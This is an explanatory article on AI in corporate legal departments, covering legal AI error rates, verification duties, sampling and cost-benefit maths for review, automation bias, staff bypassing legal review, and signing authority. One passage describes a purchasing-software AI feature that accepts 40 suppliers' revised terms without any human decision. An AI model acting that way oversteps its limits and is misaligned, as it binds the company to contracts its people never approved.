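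AI models miss many errors when proofreading contracts. *ContractScrub* tests the last check before signature, when a lawyer looks for wrong cross-references, misused defined terms and inconsistent language. It covers 3,014 items in 44 contracts (*Thomson*, 2026). Only one model found more than 60% of the errors, averaged across the error categories. People leave such errors in contracts too. Spellbook, which sells AI contract software, reports drafting errors in 60% of the public companies' contracts that it analysed (*Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*).

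A 2024 Stanford study produced the best-known figure for legal research tools, which is that they hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, but the products have changed since then. Vals AI ran a newer test of legal research in October 2025, using 200 questions. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three legal tools and ChatGPT all scored higher than the lawyers and within four points of one another. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. 'The Big Players Didn't Play'* points out that key vendors were missing and at least one took part but didn't want its results published.

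These later scores measure accuracy in general, so they don't show how far hallucination has fallen. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the tools also struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions. The oven manufacturer's question about its Wisconsin distributor was this kind of question. In tests on Indian law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found that the rate of confidently wrong answers peaked at 31.7%. The models did well on established contract principles but badly where a statute had changed the law.

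### How much must a lawyer verify?

Lawyers disagree about how much checking such error rates call for. In one example from ABA Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts may not have to read them all if she first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds those summaries accurate. Under the opinion, a tool designed for legal work may also need less independent checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

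There is a good practical argument for this flexibility. Suppose the oven manufacturer buys a competitor and inherits 1,000 supplier contracts. If a lawyer had to verify every summary, the company would either pay for the manual review that the tool was meant to replace or let her skim the contracts just to meet the requirement. A careful test on a sample would give the company better evidence of the summaries' accuracy than skimming every contract.

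The ABA meant for lawyers to check AI output. Muchman (2024), a member of its ethics committee, calls uncritical reliance on that output "almost certainly malpractice". She writes that using AI to review documents requires more independent checking than using it to generate ideas.

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both parts of the opinion. Vendors update their models and settings, so a lawyer's good experience with a tool last week may not predict today's results. The ABA itself calls the technology "a rapidly moving target". The article also cites the Stanford study, which found error rates of 17% to 33% in the kind of legal product that the opinion says may need less checking.

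On contract summaries, the National Law Review article criticizes the ABA opinion for not mentioning how important the contracts are, what a missed clause could cost, or whether the test set resembles the rest of the contracts. The article supports relying on a test that is recent, specific to the matter and tied to the actual tool and documents, but only for a first pass or limited sorting. It also says lawyers should verify "according to risk", so it is closer to the ABA in principle than its title suggests.

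The first version of California's proposed comment on competence, since narrowed, would have required lawyers to verify every AI output they used for a client. LawNext (2026) noted that it had no exception for routine work. Verifying everything addresses a weakness in risk-based checking, because lawyers often judge the risk from the AI's own output. If a summary omits an unlimited indemnity, the contract looks minor and nobody reads it.

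The strict version of the review requirement would also have made lawyers check a one-line summary of an expired nondisclosure agreement. A lawyer who has to verify 1,000 outputs by Friday will probably check most of them badly, including the important ones.

The ABA's approach to summaries is defensible if the test is large enough and the lawyer picks out the important contracts without relying on the summaries. She could, for example, use the accounts system to find the suppliers the company pays most. The allowance for familiar tools is harder to defend, because a lawyer who has "never had a problem" with a tool knows only about the errors she noticed, and she may not have looked for any.

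### What can a clean sample prove?

Opinion 512 doesn't say how many contracts to test, but the mathematics is simple. Suppose a fraction r of the AI's summaries contains a serious error. One summary picked at random is clean with probability 1 − r, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − r)^n. If a given error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, the lawyer can reasonably rule it out. The highest rate she can't rule out comes from setting (1 − r)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for r:

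r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Summaries checked, all clean | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this allows in 1,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 49 |
| 119 | 2.5% | 25 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10 |

If a lawyer checks 60 summaries and finds no errors, the sample is still too small to rule out 49 wrong summaries in the next 1,000, though there may be none. If she finds one error among the 60, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 4.9% to about 7.7%, and she should find out what caused the error before she tests any more.

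The calculation assumes that she chose the sample at random, which matters because AI errors may follow a pattern. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that legal AI's falsehoods are a foreseeable engineering risk, not random glitches. Suppose the tool fails mainly on scanned contracts with handwritten changes, which make up 5% of the 1,000. A random sample of 60 will include about three of them. Even if the lawyer finds no errors in those three, the error rate for such contracts could be as high as 63%. She should therefore test each unusual type of contract separately, or have someone read every contract of that type.

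The department also has to restart the count whenever it rewrites the prompt or the vendor replaces the model, because the old sample no longer represents the tool in use.

The calculation also depends on the checker catching every error. If she catches only 60% of them, the upper bound on the true error rate after a clean sample of 60 is about 8.1% instead of 4.9%. To lower the bound to 1%, she would need 498 clean summaries instead of 299.

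### When is a review worth its cost?

An error rate alone doesn't tell a department what to review, because a wrong date in a cleaning contract costs less than a missing liability cap. A simple rule compares the expected benefit of a review with its cost. Review a document when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that it contains a serious error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L is the loss she would then avoid, and c is the cost of the review.

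In the first of two invented cases, the AI lists the last day to cancel each of the manufacturer's 1,000 inherited contracts. A wrong date costs $800 on average, because the company pays for another term it doesn't want. A paralegal can check a date in ten minutes for $20. The review pays for itself if p × d is more than 2.5% ($20 divided by $800).

The paralegal's own sample measures p × d directly, because she would probably miss the same kinds of errors in a full review. After 60 contracts with no errors found, p × d could still be as high as 4.9%, so each further check could be worth up to $39. After 119 such contracts, that maximum falls just below the $20 cost of a check, and she can reasonably stop. The extra 59 checks cost $1,180, while checking the remaining 881 contracts would cost $17,620.

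The other case is a new contract for the heating elements in the company's ovens. The AI has marked up the supplier's draft, and a serious error could cost $500,000. A lawyer's review takes three hours and costs $600. If there is a 5% chance of a serious error and she has a 60% chance of catching it, her review is worth $15,000.

The company should keep having a lawyer review each contract, even if it gets a much better tool. The review is worth its cost whenever p × d is more than 0.12%. To show that p × d is lower, the company would need 2,495 consecutive clean reviews of similar contracts. It will never have that evidence, because it signs only 2,000 contracts of all kinds in a year.

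Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* reports that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, although it says newer evidence is starting to favour AI. If the lawyer could have marked up the heating-element contract herself in two hours, the company would save money by not using AI.

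Professional duties limit the rule because L counts only the company's losses. A company can't accept an illegal contract term just because the expected fine is less than an hour of a lawyer's time costs. A lawyer who suspects an error in a particular contract also can't ignore it just because the average error rate is low. A written calculation might help a California attorney show that she took reasonable steps to verify AI output, but SB 574 doesn't make that duty depend on whether checking saves money.

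Averages can also mislead. If one of 1,000 inherited contracts would lose the company $800,000 and the rest almost nothing, the average loss is about $800. The company should find and review that one contract whatever the sample shows.

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

The least certain number in both cases is d, the chance that the reviewer catches an error, and automation bias can lower it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting a cap that the AI wrongly rated as green. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the tool didn't flag, such as a deleted exception for source code leaks.

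*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how people handle wrong AI recommendations in legal work, although in a court rather than a legal department. It studied debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant hadn't responded. Court staff must still check that the debt buyer's papers in these cases meet the legal requirements.

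The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and then 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The students decided whether each case met each of seven requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI tool that recommended an answer on each requirement and linked it to quotations in the file. The answer key came from trained law students, three of whom had independently reviewed each case.

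Average accuracy rose from about 88% without the tool to about 94% with it, and the average time per requirement fell from 49 seconds to 37. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone had judged correctly.

But the tool's recommendations alone were right about 93% of the time, averaged across the seven requirements. The students' review improved accuracy by only about one percentage point, which Worledge and colleagues didn't find statistically significant. Since the students corrected most of the tool's mistakes but accuracy hardly changed, they must also have overruled it in many cases where it was right.

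The tool helped students catch some kinds of defects but not others. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18 requests for more money than the original complaint allowed, while those without it caught 11. But each group caught only three of the six cases with a broken chain of ownership for the debt, which took more reasoning to check. Students with the tool caught 12 of 19 defects involving the debtor's address and those without it caught 13, a difference that could easily be chance with so few defects.

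These results don't transfer directly to a legal department. The students answered yes-or-no questions from a checklist, while a lawyer reviewing a contract has to think of the questions herself. An experienced lawyer knows what a supply contract should contain, so she may catch omissions that a student wouldn't. She may also be under pressure from the sales team to finish quickly. The tool ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and reviewers might check less carefully with a newer one that is rarely wrong.

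Earlier experiments provide even less evidence about whether people catch AI errors. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The study graded the finished work but didn't measure how well the students found the AI's mistakes.

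Encountering a serious AI error may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying AI output more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and careful students may notice more fabrications. The paper leaves open whether professional experience protects practising lawyers from automation bias.

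### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Telling lawyers about automation bias is the simplest remedy. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) notes that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions it by name, though only for high-risk systems, which wouldn't ordinarily include a company's contract review tool. But awareness probably isn't enough. In Johnson v. Dunn, the firm had warned its lawyers about AI, and still nobody checked the citations.

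#### Links to the source

Linking each AI statement to the contract or case has the best direct evidence behind it. In the court experiment, accuracy improved most on requirements where the students would otherwise have had to search many pages for a fact. This fits the wider research summarized in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much but help when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A quotation that the lawyer can open in one click therefore helps her more than a paragraph about why the AI labeled the clause safe.

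However, every student who saw the AI's recommendations also saw the links, so the experiment doesn't show how much the links contributed. Links also can't reveal an omission, such as the missing Wisconsin law in the distributor memo.

#### Reading the document first

A lawyer can find omissions by reading the contract and listing her main concerns before she opens the AI's report. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The evidence comes from outside contract review, but the method suits this work because the models tested in RedlineBench did worst at choosing which problems to raise first.

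Reading the contract before the AI's report uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. A department could require it for contracts like the heating-element deal and let lawyers start from the AI's report on smaller ones. For a legal question, the lawyer could spend five minutes listing the facts and jurisdictions that might change the answer. In the distributor example, that list would probably have included Wisconsin.

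#### Planting errors

A department can also plant known errors in AI reports and count how many its reviewers catch. Airport security agencies similarly add images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Planting errors lets the department measure d instead of guessing it, but the measurement is rough. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

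Neither of the experiments with law students planted errors, so the case for planting them in legal work rests mostly on reasoning. *XLaw-JP-27B* also gives some reason for doubt, because a model's skill at spotting planted problems didn't carry over to the points on the official checklists. People might do better, but a lawyer who catches every altered date could still overlook a clause that gives the supplier too much power. The department's planted errors should include missing clauses and bad concessions as well as typing errors, and it should correct all of them before sending out any contract.

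#### A second reviewer

Two people reading the same document notice different things. The law students who prepared the answer key for the court experiment judged cases independently, and for five of the seven requirements they disagreed on 3% to 12% of decisions. The researchers therefore used three reviewers per case and took the majority view.

In the heating-element example, the first lawyer's review lowers the chance of a serious error from 5% to 2%. A second lawyer who catches 60% of the remaining errors adds $6,000 of expected value for another $600. This assumes that the second lawyer works as carefully as the first and doesn't tend to miss the same errors. If she reads only the first lawyer's notes, or skims because a colleague has already approved the contract, her review adds little.

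#### Limits on workload

The court study also shows how little time reviewers can have. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on a case and have to verify more than a dozen requirements in that time. The students who prepared the answer key took about 14 minutes.

Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, and 10% had other errors that should have reduced the amount awarded. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects that should have blocked them, but the court rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked.

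The court's reviewers were experienced, and no AI reviewing tool contributed to the errors. The students also had detailed guidelines and an explicit checklist, so time wasn't the only difference. A legal department can copy the checklist at almost no cost. It can also work out how many contracts a lawyer can review properly. If a careful review takes 45 minutes and she has five hours a day for it, she can do six. If the department sends her 30, she has ten minutes for each.

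### Does the approver only take the blame?

Some critics would say that a human approver is there mainly to take the blame. In their view, the company gets its contracts quickly, the vendor's terms disclaim responsibility for errors, and everyone can blame the lawyer who approved 30 contracts that day if something goes wrong.

The objection is correct about some reviews. If a lawyer has so little time that her chance of catching an error is close to zero, then so is p × d × L, and the company is paying for almost no protection. It may even be worse off than with no review, because the sales director will take fewer precautions if he believes a lawyer has checked the contract.

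Yet making a lawyer responsible can improve the review. Unlike a tool, she could lose her licence, so she has a reason to ask for more time, demand links to the source or refuse to approve a contract she hasn't checked. But this works only if she is able to do those things, and a junior lawyer who will be marked down for delaying deals may not be.

A general counsel can test whether an approver has any control over the risk she answers for by looking at what happens when the approver rejects a contract. She has some control if her rejection stops the contract until someone with authority resolves the problem, but not if the business unit can send the same contract to a more agreeable lawyer. If the approver rarely changes contracts, planting errors in the drafts can help show whether they are good or she is reading them carelessly.

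When there are too many contracts to review properly, the general counsel has to hire more reviewers, delay contracts or choose which ones her lawyers won't individually review. Given her duties under Rule 5.1, she shouldn't leave that choice to a lawyer who has 30 contracts to review. Contracts that nobody reads should be recorded as "not individually reviewed," with the name of the person who accepted that risk.

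## How and why do business units bypass the legal department?

A general counsel can choose which contracts her lawyers won't review only if she knows the contracts exist. Often she doesn't, because a business unit has bypassed her department. A unit bypasses the legal department when it does legal work, relies on it or signs it without the legal review that company policy requires. Work that the policy leaves to the business unit isn't bypass, even if no lawyer sees it. For example, if the oven manufacturer lets its warehouse manager order packing tape on the supplier's terms, he isn't bypassing the legal department when he does so.

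### The routes

#### Drafting with a public chatbot

Suppose a restaurant chain asks the manufacturer's regional sales manager for a maintenance contract. The manufacturer has no template for one, so he asks a free chatbot for "a simple maintenance agreement", changes the names and sends it that afternoon. Unlike the manufacturer's other contracts, this one doesn't exclude liability for a customer's lost business, so if an oven fails on a holiday weekend, the chain may claim for the meals it couldn't sell.

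Sales staff can also use a chatbot to rewrite a single clause. Checkbox's *Why Shadow Legal AI Is the Real Threat to In-House Influence* (2026) gives the example of a sales lead who has Claude rewrite an indemnity to close a deal before the quarter ends. Checkbox, which sells software for handling requests to legal departments, presents the example as typical but doesn't name a company.

Business units also use AI to draft legal documents other than contracts. Littler, an employment law firm, says in *Considerations When Using AI to Draft and Review Employee Handbooks and Policies* that many human resources professionals use general-purpose AI tools to draft new policies, revise handbooks and answer compliance questions. A workplace policy is easier to issue without a lawyer than a contract is, because there is no other party to negotiate with and often nobody has to sign.

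Suppose the manufacturer's human resources manager gets a harassment policy this way, and it commits the company to investigating every complaint within five working days. Her two-person department can't do that. An employee whose complaint waited a month could quote the policy against the company. EANE's *Can ChatGPT Write Your Employee Handbook?*, from an employers' association that sells handbook reviews, warns that AI drafts promises without accounting for whether the employer can keep them.

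#### Treating an AI answer as legal advice

The same manager asks a chatbot whether she may dismiss a technician who has been on medical leave for 12 weeks. The chatbot answers that she may, because federal law protects his job for 12 weeks, and she dismisses him the next day. The answer is roughly right about federal medical leave law, but disability law may entitle him to more time.

Mondaq's *AI For In-House HR And Counsel* advises checking the answer against the statute itself. That check would have confirmed the 12 weeks but would not have revealed the disability law.

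A manager may also turn to AI because a lawyer has already said no. *Chatbots, Counsel, And Caution* (Duprey, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability benefits claim dismissed her lawyers and relied on ChatGPT after they declined to reopen the settlement. The woman was acting for herself, but a sales director whose lawyer has rejected a clause could look for a more agreeable answer in the same way.

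#### Signing without referral

Suppose a warehouse manager has authority to sign contracts worth up to $100,000. A supplier emails him a link to renew a forklift lease for five years at a total of $60,000, and he signs it on his phone. He assumes that his signing authority lets him skip the legal department, but company policy requires a lawyer to review any lease longer than a year. He could make this mistake without AI, but an AI summary that called the terms "standard" would reassure him. Whether the lease binds the company depends largely on the authority the company gave him or appeared to give him.

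#### Splitting a purchase

Suppose a company sends contracts above $250,000 to a lawyer, and its marketing manager wants a $300,000 website. He has a chatbot turn the agency's proposal into three $100,000 orders, for design, construction and launch. He may not be trying to avoid review, since agencies often work in phases, but no lawyer sees the orders because each is below the limit.

Splitting a contract can also leave the company with worse terms. If the agency limits its liability to the fees under each order, the company can recover at most $100,000 for a failed launch. Under a single contract, the same clause would have allowed up to $300,000.

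#### Referring a deal after agreeing its terms

A sales director might promise an Ohio distributor exclusive rights to the whole state, then send the contract to the legal department on Friday for signing at five that afternoon. If the lawyer finds that another distributor already has exclusive rights in Cleveland, she can still refuse to approve the contract, but the company then has to break its promise or pay one of the distributors to give up Cleveland.

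Robert Mignanelli, a legal executive at the health care company Haleon, says in *Bypassing Legal Reviews and Procedures* (Weldon, 2023) that when lawyers join late, the final commercial approach may be legally unworkable or carry risks that the business never considered. Checkbox gives the example of a lawyer who gets the message, "FYI, this is what we sent off, can you take a look?"

Late referral is hard to count, because the company's records show that a lawyer reviewed the contract.

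#### Switching on an AI feature

An administrator of the company's purchasing software turns on a new feature that "handles routine supplier correspondence". In January, 40 suppliers send revised terms, and the feature replies to each that the company accepts. The administrator made no decision about any of the 40 contracts and may not have known that the feature could accept terms.

One common example of unapproved AI, according to Hayter's *What Is Shadow AI?* (2026), is when people switch on AI features inside approved software and nobody assesses what the features do with data. The company may have approved the software years before the features existed. The legal department may also find out late, which is part of what Icertis calls the "agentic AI visibility gap".

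### How common is bypass?

In surveys of business staff, about two-thirds admit to bypassing the legal department. Companies that sell software to legal departments sponsored all the surveys. Onit's *New Study Uncovers Fractured Dynamic Between Legal Departments and Their Enterprises* (2022) and Legal Dive describe the two largest, which Onit commissioned. Today's General Counsel's *LawVu's David Lancelot Talks Research on the Cost of Legal Friction* (2025) covers a survey by the research company IDC for LawVu. The newest is Streamline AI's *The True Business Cost of Legal Friction* (2026).

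| Sponsor and date | People surveyed | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|
| Onit, January 2022 | 4,000 employees in the United States, Britain, France and Germany | 65% knowingly bypass the legal department and its policies |
| Onit, November 2022 | 4,000 employees in the same countries | 67% bypass it although they know this breaks company policy |
| LawVu, 2025 | More than 350 business and legal leaders in the United States, Britain and Australia | 70% of the business leaders have bypassed legal processes |
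| Streamline AI, 2026 | 467 professionals in sales, human resources, marketing, product, finance and compliance | 66% bypass formal legal channels at least occasionally to keep projects moving |

The last column gives the answers as sponsors and reporters described them, which may not match the wording of the questions. For example, Above the Law (2022) describes Onit's first result as the share of employees "likely to bypass" legal on deals. That wording makes the result a prediction about future behaviour, while Onit presents it as an admission.

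These figures also count people rather than contracts. Suppose 100 managers handle 50 contracts each in a year, and 66 of the managers skip legal review once. Then 66% of managers have bypassed the department, but only 66 of 5,000 contracts, or 1.3%, went unreviewed. The real share of unreviewed contracts could be that low or much higher.

Both Onit surveys took place before generative AI was common in offices, so business units were clearly bypassing their lawyers before they had the technology. The later figures are about the same, so there is no sign in them that AI has led more people to bypass their lawyers, although the sponsors asked different people different questions. AI may still have increased the amount of legal work each of those people does alone, which none of these figures measure.

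The American share was the lowest of the four countries in both Onit surveys, but it rose from 53% to 63% in ten months. ChatGPT can't have contributed much to that rise, because OpenAI didn't release it until November 30, 2022.

### Unapproved tools are a separate problem

Many surveys that seem to be about bypass measure whether people use AI tools that their company hasn't approved, a practice often called shadow AI. Such a survey would miss a sales manager who drafts a contract with an approved AI tool and signs it without legal review, but would count a lawyer who pastes the same contract into her personal ChatGPT account and then checks every clause.

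The main danger of an unapproved tool is to confidential information, and even a perfect legal review afterwards can't undo a disclosure. Hayter mentions an incident involving the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, in which someone accidentally uploaded a large part of a highly confidential contract to the public version of ChatGPT instead of an enterprise version.

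Legal departments break these controls too. Axiom, which supplies lawyers to companies, commissioned Wakefield Research's 2024 survey of 300 in-house counsel at American companies with at least $50 million in annual revenue (Axiom, *Gambling with Business Risk*). Provow's *AI in Legal Departments* (2024) reports that 81% acknowledged using AI tools their company hadn't approved, and 83% used tools it hadn't provided.

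Some of this use may not have broken any rules, since 47% of respondents said their company had no AI policy, and such a company may have no formal way to approve a tool. But even if all of them were among the 81% who used unapproved tools, at least 34% of respondents must have used such tools without reporting that their company lacked a policy.

*A Shadow AI Crisis Is Brewing in the GC's Office* (Artiga-Purcell, 2025) reports that 46% of the lawyers in Axiom's survey who had no AI training were using these tools to draft contracts. Artiga-Purcell is general counsel of Kiteworks, which sells compliance software, and "crisis" is probably too strong a word, since the survey answers don't show what the lawyers uploaded. Still, the figures make it awkward for a legal department to criticize the sales team for using a free chatbot.

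More recent surveys give lower figures, though for different groups. Zimick (2026), in *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow*, reports that 36% of professionals in corporate tax, legal and compliance work use AI tools their organizations haven't approved. In a LexisNexis survey, 53% of professionals used generative AI without formal approval. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes an IBM-sponsored study in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs but only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employer. Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and IBM all sell AI products to companies, and none of these percentages measures how often people skipped legal review.

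### Why people do it

Business staff most often say they bypass the legal department because it is slow. In Legal Dive's account of the second Onit survey, 71% said that it often takes days or weeks to get a response from the legal department. Streamline AI reports that 63% wait at least four business days for a routine contract review, and that 80% have little or no view of a request's progress after they submit it, which may lead them to expect a long wait. A chatbot answers at once. Checkbox gives the hypothetical example of a seller choosing between two days in the legal department's intake process and 90 seconds with Claude.

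Unclear thresholds let people bypass the legal department without meaning to. If the policy requires review of "material contracts", a manager has to guess which contracts are material, probably from the price. Rules on AI are often unclear to staff too. In the LexisNexis survey, 42% of the professionals weren't sure whether their organization had a generative AI policy.

Sales incentives reward a quick signature. Suppose a seller earns a 5% commission on a $300,000 contract if the customer signs by September 30. An extra week of legal review could cost him $15,000, but the company would bear any loss from a badly drafted indemnity, perhaps years later, when he may have left. Lawyers can make the conflict worse. Thomson Reuters warns in-house counsel that unnecessary risk aversion delays deals.

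Streamline AI also reports that more than half of respondents had personally lost a deal to legal delay in the past year. This seems high for a survey that included human resources and compliance staff, who seldom handle deals. Salespeople may also blame legal delay for losing deals that would have failed anyway.

Commission can't be the whole explanation. In Onit's first survey, only 37% of procurement staff, who don't usually earn commission, reported positive relations with the legal department, compared with 43% of sales staff. Good relations don't prevent bypass either. Human resources and finance had the best relations with lawyers, at 62%, yet Littler describes human resources staff drafting policies with general AI tools.

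The only new cause is that AI text looks professional. A manager who wrote his own contract in 2020 could usually see that it looked amateurish, and might have gone to a lawyer out of embarrassment. A chatbot gives him numbered clauses, defined terms and a signature block, so he may sincerely believe that the legal work is done. Mondaq's *AI Use In The Workplace* describes AI output that appears authoritative but is inaccurate, incomplete or invented, and notes that employees often use AI tools without coordinating with the legal department.

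Lawyers may not notice the problem. Above the Law reports that 91% of the corporate legal staff in Onit's survey thought their dealings with colleagues were exemplary. Consulting Magazine (2025) reports that in a KPMG Law US survey of 50 executives, only 30% of those outside legal thought that people in the company viewed the legal team as a critical partner.

David Lancelot, LawVu's chief legal officer, described to Today's General Counsel a cycle in which overworked lawyers become more cautious because they lack time to examine risks properly. Their caution slows the business down, and people stop sending them work. He recalls overhearing a colleague at a large e-commerce company say "don't tell legal".

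### How a few more contracts create a long wait

A legal department can become slow even if its lawyers work as fast as ever. The mathematics of waiting lines, called queueing theory, shows how. If one lawyer can review μ contracts a day and λ arrive, the average time from a contract's arrival to the end of its review is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

For a lawyer who can review ten short contracts a day, the formula gives these results:

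| Contracts arriving per day | Share of her time in use | Average time to finish | Average number in her queue, including the one under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a day | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |

The wait for legal review grows quickly as the workload nears capacity because contracts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet hour on Monday to review contracts that arrive on Thursday. Suppose a reviewer who can handle ten contracts a day is ill for one day. If eight arrive each day, she returns to eight extra contracts and has room for two a day, so she catches up in four working days. If an average of 9.9 arrive each day, she has room for only one extra contract every ten days, and catching up takes 99 working days.

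#### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that one lawyer reviews contracts in the order they arrive. It also assumes that contracts arrive at random and that her review times vary widely around the average, following an exponential distribution. The average arrival rate and review time are assumed to stay constant, and nobody is assumed to withdraw a contract because the wait is too long.

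Waits in real departments can be shorter or longer than the model predicts. They would be shorter if several lawyers shared one queue, and the average wait before a review starts would be half as long if every review took the same time. A rush at the end of the quarter would make waits longer. The ten-day figure is also a long-run average, and if a lawyer started with an empty queue, the average wait would take years to come close to it.

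Ten contracts a day is a fast pace. *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year*, a survey by LegalOn, which sells contract review software, found that in-house teams spend an average of 3.1 hours on each contract. At that speed, a lawyer can review about 2.6 contracts in an eight-hour day. If 95% of her time is in use, the average contract takes almost eight working days, including time spent waiting, compared with two days at the faster pace.

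#### What AI changes

Suppose AI helps the sales team draft contracts faster, and the number reaching the lawyer, who can review 10 a day, rises from 8 a day to 9.5. A 19% increase in contracts quadruples the average turnaround, from half a day to two days. If the AI drafts also depart from the company's template and take longer to check, her capacity might fall to 9.7 a day. The average turnaround then rises to five days, which gives the sales team another reason to bypass her.

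A faster first pass can offset this. If AI helps the lawyer review 12 contracts a day instead of 10, the average wait with 9.5 arrivals a day is 0.4 days, slightly shorter than before anyone used AI. To bring the wait back to half a day, she needs to review 11.5 a day. In this model, the wait stays the same if her capacity grows by as many contracts a day as arrivals do. If she gains the time by skimming, the company gets its contracts back sooner but with more errors.

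Vendors' surveys suggest that such gains happen, though not everywhere. Ironclad (2026), which sells contract software, reports that 50% of respondents see faster contract turnaround with AI. But Bloomberg Law's *Legal Teams Lean More on Outside Providers and AI, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that legal teams also have a heavier workload and are using more outside providers and AI to meet it. Mary O'Carroll, a legal consultant whom Ironclad quotes, calls the idea that technology will reduce workloads "a myth". Self-service templates could reduce the number of contracts that reach lawyers.

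#### How bypass hides the delay

In practice, people withdraw contracts when the wait is too long, and a small amount of bypass can make a struggling department look efficient. Suppose the business units produce 9.9 contracts a day that need review but sign one in twenty without telling the lawyer. She receives about 9.4 a day, and the average turnaround falls from ten days to 1.7. Her reports show the quicker turnaround but not the bypassed contracts because, as Checkbox points out, legal software counts only the matters that came through intake.

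The general counsel could look for the missing contracts by comparing the company's payments to suppliers with the contracts on file. But if she forbids business units to bypass the legal department and doesn't add capacity, those contracts will return to the queue and the average will climb back towards ten days.

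## What are the legal consequences when no lawyer reviewed the work?

American contract law doesn't generally require legal review, so a contract can bind a company even if no lawyer has read it. This is true whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. A company also usually can't escape a bad term by showing that its employee signed the contract without reading it. The main question is whether the signer had the authority to commit the company.

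### Does the contract bind the company?

The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the law on this question in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't law, but courts often follow it. It distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

An employee has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what the company has told or shown him, that it wants him to act as he does. He has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes that he can act for the company, and if that belief comes from something the company said or did. He can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

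In a new example, the oven manufacturer's sales director may sign contracts worth up to $100,000. A hospital group wants to buy ovens and three years of repairs for $450,000, a contract only a vice-president may sign. On the last day of the quarter, the director has a chatbot draft the contract and signs it himself, with his title under his name. Company policy requires legal review, but no lawyer sees the contract. It promises a technician at any of the group's hospitals within four hours and a credit of $500 for every hour of delay, with no limit on the total credits.

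The director had no actual authority, because he knew his signing limit. But he probably had apparent authority. The company gave him his title and sent him to negotiate, and last year it delivered ovens to the same hospitals under a smaller contract he had signed. The hospital group could reasonably conclude that he was allowed to sell ovens and repairs. The signing limit and the review rule appear only in an internal policy that the group has never seen. The company would probably have to keep his promise. If technicians arrive an average of ten hours late for 40 repairs, it would owe $200,000 in credits.

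The company could easily have told the hospital group about the limit, and the group had no easy way to discover it.

The internal rule can free the company from the contract if the other party knew about it. If the manufacturer's quotation said that sales above $100,000 need a vice-president's signature, the group couldn't reasonably rely on the director's. An unusual transaction can have the same effect, because a reasonable buyer would ask questions. For example, the group couldn't reasonably assume that a sales director can give away the company's patents or lend it $2 million. The company would also have a good defence if the only evidence of authority were the director's own email saying "I can sign this".

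A company can protect itself by printing its signing limits on quotations and order forms. Printing them only in its contract templates isn't enough, because an employee who has a chatbot write the contract doesn't use the template. The company also has to follow the limits itself. If it regularly performs contracts that only the sales director signed, customers could reasonably conclude that the limits no longer apply.

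The director may be personally liable whether or not the contract binds the company. If it does, he has exceeded his authority and may owe the company for the loss. If it doesn't, the hospital group may have a claim against him, because someone who signs for a company ordinarily promises that he has the authority to do so.

In some countries, there is less room for dispute about who can bind a company. In Germany, a company can enter an employee in the public commercial register as a *Prokurist*, who can bind it to almost any business transaction except the sale or mortgage of land. The company's internal limits on that power generally have no effect on the other party.

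### Are an employee's AI chats privileged?

Once the manufacturer refuses to pay the credits, the hospital group may sue and ask for the director's chats. One of his prompts might read, "We only have technicians near half of these hospitals, but make it sound like full coverage." With that prompt, the group could allege fraud as well as breach of contract.

Courts generally treat AI prompts and outputs like any other electronic record, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A party must produce relevant records within its control, and a user who can log in and export a chat history probably controls it. Boies Schiller Flexner's *Are AI Chatbot Prompts Discoverable?* advises companies to expect requests for prompts employees entered in personal accounts as well as company ones.

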